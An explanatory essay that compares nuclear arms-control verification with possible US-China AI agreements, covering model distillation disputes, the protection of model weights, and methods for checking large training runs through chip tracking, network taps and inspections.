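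Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that AI's offensive abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. He thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have reached the same conclusion. But delaying malicious users' access still gives defenders time to repair their systems. Mediafax quotes a summary of research on 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April. These firms disclosed about 120 percent more software flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms. The gain shrank to about 40 percent in a comparison with large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, which also makes the comparison imperfect, but even the lower figure suggests that a few months of restricted access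 can be useful.

### Learning from a model without its weights

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

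Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It also reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

By October Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude, and its figures were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The operators allegedly added an instruction to every request that made Claude set out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then used the results to train its Qwen models. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly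 passing its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's.

These are accusations by a competitor, based largely on its own records. They are detailed enough to take seriously, but the number of exchanges is not a measure of how much the other models gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of that benefit as the core question. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the full explanation, since the model was also the largest open one so far and its preliminary score fell on the existing trend for Chinese models.

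Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported that new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Z.ai, one of the companies Anthropic had named as responsible, did not immediately respond. If distillation was essential, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027, though the chip shortage will make the cause hard to isolate. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three weeks after the announcement, too soon to be a good test.

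Distillation also makes online access a weaker bargaining tool, because a country that had trained its own model on the provider's answers could keep using that model after the provider cut off its access. The country would still need chips and engineers for the training, and its model would probably be worse than the original.

### Guarding the file

Stolen uranium is missing from the inventory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company may discover the theft late or not at all. Its best chance is to catch the file as it is being sent out. If a laboratory limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a one-terabyte model to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to send it, and the text sent to customers would still fit well within the limit. The limit would not stop an employee who copied the weights to a disk, or soldiers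 who had seized the data centre.

Laboratories publish few details of their security, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it would withstand a determined intelligence service. The Soviet spies at Los Alamos are a discouraging precedent. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe argue that stricter secrecy can badly damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

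### Bomb designs leaked too

Supporters of nuclear-style controls reasonably point out that bomb designs can be copied too. The designs leaked, but controls on nuclear material still slowed the spread of the bomb.

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy four years later, after spending much of that time finding uranium and building plants to make plutonium. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan then needed about a decade to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. His network later sold Libya centrifuge parts and a bomb design. When Libya gave up its programme, it had the design but had not produced the enriched uranium for a bomb.

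These cases show that governments can control a technology after its secrets are out if another necessary ingredient stays scarce. This reasoning applies well to AI training methods, because a rival that learns how OpenAI trains its models still needs a very large number of chips to train its own.

Model weights differ from weapon drawings because they are the finished product of training. Libya's drawings saved it some design work, but it still had to enrich uranium, which is slow and expensive. Somebody who steals a model's weights avoids both the research and the training run, and needs only enough chips to run the model. For Kimi K3 that could be eight, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Chip controls can therefore delay a country that wants to build its own frontier model much more than one that has obtained somebody else's.

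Khan's customers also had to receive heavy machinery. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, two months before Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program. They would have had no such opportunity if the cargo had been a file sent over an encrypted connection.

### Sharing the benefits

Copying also makes AI models cheaper to share than nuclear technology. Under Atoms for Peace, every additional research reactor had to be built and fuelled. A developer could give the same model to fifty countries for little more than the cost of giving it to one, though each country would still need chips and electricity to run it.

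AISI lists several advantages of open models for recipients, who can run them on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their needs, and rely on a version that nobody else can change or withdraw. This permanence would protect them from a sudden suspension like Anthropic's in the summer of 2026, but it also means that a dangerous model cannot be recalled once it is published.

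A treaty could ease this conflict by providing the weights of older models but only online access to the newest ones. Sharing a model's weights adds little danger once people can download an equally capable model elsewhere. But that also makes the weights less valuable to receive, so poorer countries might gain more from chips, electricity and help adapting a model to their languages.

Governments could also share safety methods, though doing so would sometimes risk exposing their own secrets. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and considerable trust, because each side might expose sensitive information. An American laboratory could easily send China a list of test questions, but explaining why its own model had failed them might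 reveal how it had trained the model.

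## How was compliance with nuclear agreements checked?

Governments checked compliance with nuclear agreements by counting large weapons such as missiles, measuring stocks of nuclear material and monitoring for nuclear tests. All of these left physical traces, and a country needed them to build a usable arsenal. How much a government could see depended partly on what its rival was willing to show. In the INF Treaty talks, the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about inspections after they had agreed which missiles to abolish.

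### Watching from a distance

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with SALT I and the ABM Treaty using their own satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means", and presumably spies. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections because it feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Satellites were enough because SALT I capped missile launchers, and a launcher on land was usually a concrete silo that took a long time to build and could not move. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but SALT I did not limit warheads.

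Satellite checks still needed some cooperation. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and later rules banned jamming them or hanging nets over mobile missiles. Some treaties also required a country to open the roofs of certain buildings so that satellites could see the missiles inside.

Test bans were harder to verify for underground explosions than for atmospheric ones. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive particles that other countries can collect far from the site. An underground test may release almost nothing into the air, but it shakes the ground, as earthquakes do. Seismologists can estimate the location of either from when seismic waves reach different stations, but in the early 1960s they could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake.

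### Three inspections or seven

The United States wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. According to a chronology in TIME, the Americans suggested 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union responded in August 1960 by offering three. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to seven, and the Soviets were again talking about two or three.

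*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 14 percent chance of visiting the right one with seven inspections, and a 6 percent chance with three. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would improve the odds, and a country that carried out several tests would run a greater risk. But seismologists could not determine whether a 14 percent chance would deter Khrushchev if a 6 percent chance would not.

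Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that whether verification is "adequate" depends on how much of the remaining risk politicians will tolerate, as well as on the quality of the instruments. Politicians can also use real uncertainty for their own purposes. For example, a country could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be fairly easy and treated the possibility as reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the test secret. Each side set its standard of proof according to what it thought of the treaty.

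On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators in Moscow that he would permit no inspections, withdrawing his earlier offer to allow some. According to the State Department, they answered that their governments still preferred a complete test ban but would accept the narrower one they had proposed in 1962, without inspections. The three governments signed the narrower ban 21 days after the talks opened, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

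The treaty left out underground tests because they were the only kind that required inspectors. This made agreement possible but had a serious drawback, since both superpowers went on developing new warheads underground until the 1990s. The American demand for inspections may have been stricter than necessary. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson reported the government's view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons, but argued that recent advances in seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

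### Inspectors at the factory gate

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty of 1987 were small enough to travel on trucks, so satellites could easily lose track of them. The American and Soviet governments therefore told each other how many they had and where, and sent inspectors to check these declarations against the missiles and watch their destruction. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspections continued for another ten years, and Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, counts about 850 in all.

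Inspectors also had to make sure that nobody was building new banned missiles. A factory at Votkinsk, in central Russia, could still legally assemble the SS-25, a long-range missile, but part of the SS-25 closely resembled part of the banned SS-20. American monitors, about 30 at a time, lived beside the factory and watched its fence and exits but never went in. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate, where the monitors could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it. Soviet monitors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah.

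New START relied on exchanges of data rather than monitoring at factory gates, which American negotiators had come to regard as expensive and not very useful. Each side listed its missiles, bombers and bases, identified individual weapons by serial number, and updated the list when something moved. The other side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts opened the front of a missile and put soft covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

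Eighteen visits could deter cheating at many more sites than inspectors would see, because the declarations were detailed. If Russia had reported only its total number of missiles, the United States would have had to visit most of the bases to disprove it. Because Russia gave a separate figure for each base, a single visit could expose a false report. But inspectors went only to declared sites, so intelligence agencies had to look for hidden ones. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, three years before it expired.

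### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

IAEA inspectors check a country's nuclear material much as auditors check a warehouse. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a bomb. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency estimates that one bomb requires eight kilograms of plutonium and uses that amount as its threshold, though critics think less would be enough.

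A government could steal this amount by emptying a few containers or by taking a little from many. Inspectors guard against the first by weighing or scanning a large number of containers quickly, because a nearly empty one is easy to notice. For the second, they measure a random sample precisely. If somebody has taken material from a tenth of the containers in a large store, the chance that a sample of 22 includes at least one of these is

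1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.90,

or about 90 percent. The same sample gives nearly the same result whether the store holds 500 containers or 50,000. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material, and no country is known to have diverted a bomb's worth from a plant under comprehensive safeguards.

This arithmetic is useless for an undeclared plant. Iraq's secret programme came close to producing a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. Part of it occupied buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting, but the programme came to light only after Iraq had lost the war.

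The governments that designed the system around 1970 had mostly relied on intelligence agencies to find secret plants. They also thought few countries could build such plants and letting inspectors go wherever they liked was politically impossible. After Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, gave it more powers. Countries that accept it must report on uranium mines, research, and factories that make centrifuges, even if these sites hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can generally visit them at 24 hours' notice and take samples almost anywhere in the country.

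The agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. When it reported on 2021, 132 countries had both kinds of agreement in force, and it was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared activities.

### When openness is dangerous

Iraq obstructed inspectors again after the Gulf War, and many American officials took this as proof that it was still hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly afraid for his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on the inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also organised his bodyguard, and he slept in the palaces that were large enough to hide a laboratory. Inspectors could not have searched for weapons thoroughly enough to satisfy the United States without also learning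 things that could help someone kill him.

Coe and Vaynman built a general theory on this problem. Any agreement has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be caught, and it must not reveal so much that the other side could exploit the information in a war or an arms race. The first condition, in slightly simplified form, is

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

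Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme produces a weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors discover a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and they could offer all of these savings as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheater gains from a new weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

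With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the temptation is 4, and the condition holds only if *τ* is at least one third. Satellites that would discover one secret programme in five are not enough, but inspectors who would discover half of them are enough, unless they learn so much that their own government would do better to use the information and abandon the agreement. No agreement is possible if every level of access either reveals too little to reassure one side or is too dangerous for the other.

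A government may want to hide weakness as well as strength. Britain opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because its stocks of war material were so low, and the minister in charge of the navy feared exposing "the bareness of the cupboard".

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can check compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. In the second round of talks, they asked for access to only one production site and designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Both governments could accept this arrangement, although it would miss some violations.

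By then, Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. So the danger of being inspected was partly a matter of opinion, like the "adequacy" of verification in 1963. This makes Coe and Vaynman's theory harder to test, because often the only evidence of how dangerous leaders thought inspections were is what they were prepared to accept. Iraq is stronger evidence for the theory, since Saddam resisted the most intrusive inspections when he no longer had the weapons.

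A neutral inspectorate could in principle report whether a country was complying and keep everything else it learned secret. But both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq gave other governments a good reason not to.

### Missile silos and fermenters

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies make the problem worse than others. It compares weapons technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell permitted from forbidden uses, and by integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and the more integrated the technology is, the more they will learn about things the agreement doesn't cover.

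| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Missiles in silos: satellites were enough | Warships: intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: governments accepted close inspection | Biotechnology: a ban without verification |

Long-range missiles became easier to recognise. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the time of SALT I, most land-based missiles were in silos at military bases, while space rockets still stood on open pads. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Both changes probably helped, because sharper satellite photographs are of limited use if the two kinds of rocket look the same.

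The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and research on defending against a disease looks much like research on spreading it. Inspectors would therefore have needed access to many laboratories, including commercial ones with valuable secrets. The negotiators left verification out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections.

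The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention anyway. It had already given up its own biological weapons because it thought they had little military use, and it assumed that the Soviet Union would see little point in cheating. But the Soviet Union invested heavily in a secret programme that other countries found hard to detect. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that having no treaty might have been better. Later negotiations on a verification protocol failed, partly because biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections. Daley adds that governments quarrelled over export controls and research on defences, so technology was not the only obstacle.

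Chemical weapons are a difficult case for the theory because governments agreed to intrusive inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, even though chemical plants are also hard to classify from outside and their products are used throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the chemical industry was older, already heavily regulated, and had fewer secrets to lose than biotechnology. This is convincing as history, but the two properties alone would not have predicted the outcome. Daley places the chip clusters that train frontier AI somewhere between silos and laboratories, because they are easy to see but are used for many kinds of work.

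### How well did it work?

Baker reviewed the record of three types of nuclear agreement and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each. Earlier and weaker systems did worse. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that ordinary safeguards missed.

| Type of agreement | Strongest system of checks | Known record | How long it took to develop |
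|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Found undeclared activity in Iran; otherwise hardly tested | 40 years from the founding of the IAEA |
| American and Russian limits | Data exchange, inspections and satellites | One allegation of serious secret cheating, against Russia | 15 years from SALT I to the INF Treaty |
| Test bans | A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations | Detected all six North Korean tests | Two decades of expert work before the 1996 treaty |

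This record is good, but the evidence is limited. It covers only the strongest system of each type, which leaves out most of the failures, because governments usually strengthened the checks after something had gone wrong. Few countries have seriously tried to cheat the improved systems, perhaps because the checks deterred them or because they had little wish to cheat. The clearest success is the sensor network's detection of North Korea's nuclear tests, but North Korea announced those tests and was not trying to muffle them.

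The allegation against Russia is ambiguous too. In 2014 the United States accused it of secretly developing and testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so American intelligence found the missile without them. But the accusation did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty.

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic that governments could check rules on large-scale AI training if they prepared in advance. The nuclear history supports the advice to start early with limited checks. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors, and the superpowers admitted each other's inspectors to medium-range missile sites before long-range ones. In the IAEA's first years, governments would have considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty, and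 they accepted them only after decades of milder inspections.

Experts began working out how to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests about twenty years before a treaty existed, so they could test their methods on real earthquakes and explosions while negotiations were stalled. AI has nothing comparable yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the technologies needed for verification still have to be built or properly tested.

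## Could compliance with an AI agreement be checked?

Outsiders can already find most of the data centres large enough to train a frontier model, but they cannot confirm what the chips inside are computing. Tools that might let them do so are still at the design or small-pilot stage. A government that wanted firm evidence in December 2026 would have to rely mainly on sending inspectors into its rival's data centres and questioning the staff.

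How much there is to check depends on the rule. Daley examines a fairly modest one, under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Neither would allow an undeclared or unmonitored run of that size, but both could keep developing whatever they liked. Each would get warning of the other's large runs, which Daley thinks they might want if neither expected a small lead to last.

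### One training run in numbers

The following figures are an illustration. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. The run therefore takes

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> chip-seconds.

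A developer who wants to finish the training run in 100 days needs about 290,000 chips. Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so together they draw about 400 megawatts, half of what the city of San Diego uses on average. Grok 4, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI gives a figure, took about half as much computation.

A 400-megawatt site is hard to hide, but observing it would not reveal whether the run was taking place there. In June 2025 the largest known data centre had only just reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Three sites could each draw more than 800 megawatts for their computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*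 (2026). Any of them could carry out the run and still use about half its capacity to serve customers. Satellites would show construction, which takes about two years for a gigawatt site, but not when an undeclared run began.

A lower limit on training compute makes even the training site hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for checking or enforcing AI agreements. Four would forbid training above a set limit, which ranges from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations. The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft that would have the United States and China lead a halt. A training run just above that limit would need only about 290 H100 chips, drawing 0.4 megawatts for 100 days. No satellite would detect such a run,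 so the draft depends on tracking the chips.

### How fast a threshold ages

If better methods cut the computation needed to train the same model by two-thirds, about 97,000 chips and 135 megawatts are enough. The training run also falls to a third of the threshold, so the developer no longer has to declare it.

Nobody knows how quickly this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. In the highest estimate, the requirement halves every two months. That estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers have drafted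 plans for restraining AI development.

The table applies these rates to the example. Its last column uses 10,000 chips because satellites become unreliable at finding sites smaller than that.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Chips needed after one year | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| To a half | 145,000 | Almost five years |
| To a sixth | 48,000 | Just under two years |
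| To a tenth | 29,000 | About a year and a half |
| To a sixtieth | 4,800 | About ten months |

These estimates rest on poor data, because developers often do not publish how much computation they used, and some tune their models to do well on the tests that researchers use to compare them. MIRI's figure also measures the computation needed to repeat what another developer has already done, which is easier than doing it first.

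A small cluster may also be unable to benefit from some of the improvement. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a modern network design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If most progress is like this, a developer with few chips gains less from new ideas than a large laboratory does. But Epoch AI attributes another large part of the progress to better training data, which a small developer might be able to use just as well.

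Even the slower rates would be awkward for a treaty. If the computation needed for a given capability fell tenfold every year for five years, the length of SALT I, three chips could do the work of the original 290,000. Frontier developers are also increasing the computation they use about fivefold each year, so a fixed threshold would require them to declare more and more ordinary commercial models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that rapid progress may require governance structures that can adapt quickly. The parties could agree to lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would extend the agreement to more companies and smaller buildings.

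Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, including work that makes training cheaper. One way to check compliance would be to track researchers and interview them regularly, since few people can advance frontier AI. Barnett concedes that this would work far less well once AI systems could do the research themselves. Daley treats the computation threshold only as a temporary warning sign, which the parties will have to replace as the technology changes.

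### What an inspector would need to know

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must both confirm that declared work is what the developer claims and rule out undeclared work, whether it is done in spare computing time at known data centres or at unreported sites. Under Daley's rule, the undeclared work matters most, because a government that wanted to cheat would not declare its run.

Inspectors can check a known site by multiplying its number of chips by the hours in the period, subtracting the chip-hours they can explain, and seeing whether enough remain for a forbidden run. The example run would take about 700 million chip-hours. Colossus 2 provides about 13 billion H100-hours in a year, so the run would use little more than five percent of them. Auditors could therefore explain 94 percent of the site's chip-hours and still miss the entire run.

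Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks and think that any one of them, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. Three use technology: security features in the chips, taps on the network between the chips, and power meters combined with re-running some of the computing work. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table adds methods from other proposals.

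| Method | What it shows | What it gives away | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a country has, and where | Total computing power, perhaps including military sites | Outsiders have a partial count; inspectors could start at once |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites and their rough capacity | Little, since rivals collect this anyway | In use |
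| Tamper-evident logs | Which jobs the chips did | Experiments, customers and research priorities | Proposed for outside audit |
| Reports from chips | Which code and model ran | The model itself, if the chip's security fails | Some features common; not proof against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same, unless the device filters it | Small pilots |
| Power meters and re-running samples | Whether declared jobs are genuine and account for the power used | Code, data and model, to whoever controls the checking computers | Small pilots |
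| Inspectors | Chips, cables, and whether machines are off | The layout and purpose of a site | Ready once governments allow it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Whatever the staff know | Ready, but of uncertain value |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Sources, if a government reveals its evidence | In use |

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. But it has matched only 15 percent of the chips to the data centres that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the others but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, more than three times as many as are needed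 in the example.

Rodriguez and Cox, who support an agreement, give a more encouraging figure in their summary of a podcast about a proposed slowdown called Plan A. They say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. This is compatible with Epoch AI's 15 percent, which counts only what outsiders have confirmed from public sources. But one percent of 20 million chips is 200,000, and anyone who could assemble them would finish the example run in about five months. Rodriguez and Cox reply that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. That is a good answer to the fear of losing a race, but it is less reassuring if a single dangerous model could do the harm.

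New chips are easier to track, because so few companies make them or the high-speed memory they need. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips and leave cameras behind. Alternatively, they could estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from servers in known places. This would expose less information than a visit, but it would fail if someone extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

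Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outside analysts look for data centres by combining news reports and satellite images with building permits and company statements, then estimate each site's power and computing capacity. The main clue is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed every one below. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

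Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, use power steadily day and night. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. The amount of power used also does not show whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Finding out what the chips did

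The simplest evidence is an AI company's own records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every computing job and the chips, hours, code and data it used. Every two weeks the company would publish the share of its computing that went into making models more capable, and an outside auditor would check the figures. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. With stronger audits, they expect an error of about six percent.

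An audit with an error of that size could confirm a slowdown. In their example, work on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing, and auditors could hardly miss a drop of 46 points. But six percent of a year's computing at Colossus 2 is slightly more than the entire example run, so the audit might not rule out one large undeclared project.

Chips could also produce records that their owner cannot easily alter. Many already have secure boot, which lets a machine start only approved software, and some Nvidia chips can run programs in a sealed area that hides them from the machine's owner. With further work, a chip might digitally sign a record of the code it had run. This would give a closer view than any other method, but a government would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. China and the United States would each have reason to doubt a chip designed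 by the other.

Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem, because both governments can examine them before installation. A network tap copies the data that chips send one another, and a computer then checks whether the traffic fits the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The proposal does not address undeclared chips.

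A tap or a log is more convincing if inspectors can repeat part of the work and get the same result. Power meters then show whether the declared jobs account for all the activity at the site. Inspectors must repeat the work on computers that both governments trust, because the developer has to load its code, data and model onto them. Repeating one percent of the example run would take 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 2,900 chips running for 100 days, so inspectors would have to settle for much smaller samples or build a sizeable data centre of their own.

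The existing trials are tiny by comparison. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Lucid's arrangement is more valuable to diplomats, because a rival government will want to know how a device failed as well as how it worked.

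Progress has been slower than some researchers hoped. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring processor in less than two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concluded on 1 December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. Specialists broadly agree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". The July appeal by employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked for such tools because they did not yet exist.

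Chinese scholars have joined this work, which was once only American. They helped write *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which considers how governments could turn broad aims into claims that can be checked. It too found that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Inspectors in place of instruments

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who cannot read a chip's records can still count the chips, inspect the cables and monitor the entrances.

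One of the methods Scher and Thiergart favour is limiting the connections between groups of chips. During a large training run, chips must constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering a customer sends out only text. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

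If even that seemed too uncertain, the owner could switch off the chips while inspectors from the rival country watched. This is the strongest evidence of compliance available today, but the owner would lose the income and research the chips would have produced. A treaty signed now might therefore begin by closing data centres, which could reopen as better instruments became available. The instruments would mainly reduce the cost of complying with an agreement. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, far less than leaving the world's AI chips idle.

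Staff are another source of information that requires no new technology. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, and inspectors could interview engineers separately and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready but cannot say how well they would work, because the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in a secret military project may stay silent because they believe in the project or fear prison. Interviews can also expose trade secrets, so the questions would have to be narrow.

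Scher and Thiergart's optimism depends on their assumption that an agreement would have strong political support. Using inspectors instead of instruments means that governments have to negotiate access rather than develop technology. Governments that want an agreement badly enough could start inspections quickly, but neither the United States nor China has offered to let the other into its data centres.

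### What the methods would miss

Undeclared sites are the most obvious gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government is trying to hide it. The example run uses 290,000 chips, which is safely above that range, but a threefold gain in efficiency would reduce the number to 97,000, just inside it. Barnett adds that a government with nothing to hide may still refuse to open its military data centres, which would leave its rival unable to tell whether it was hiding anything.

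Developers can also split work across several sites, each of which might fall below an agreement's size threshold even if together they exceed it. Inspectors would have to add up work by project instead of by building, possibly across several countries and cloud companies. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need help from other governments. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors facing a determined state might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

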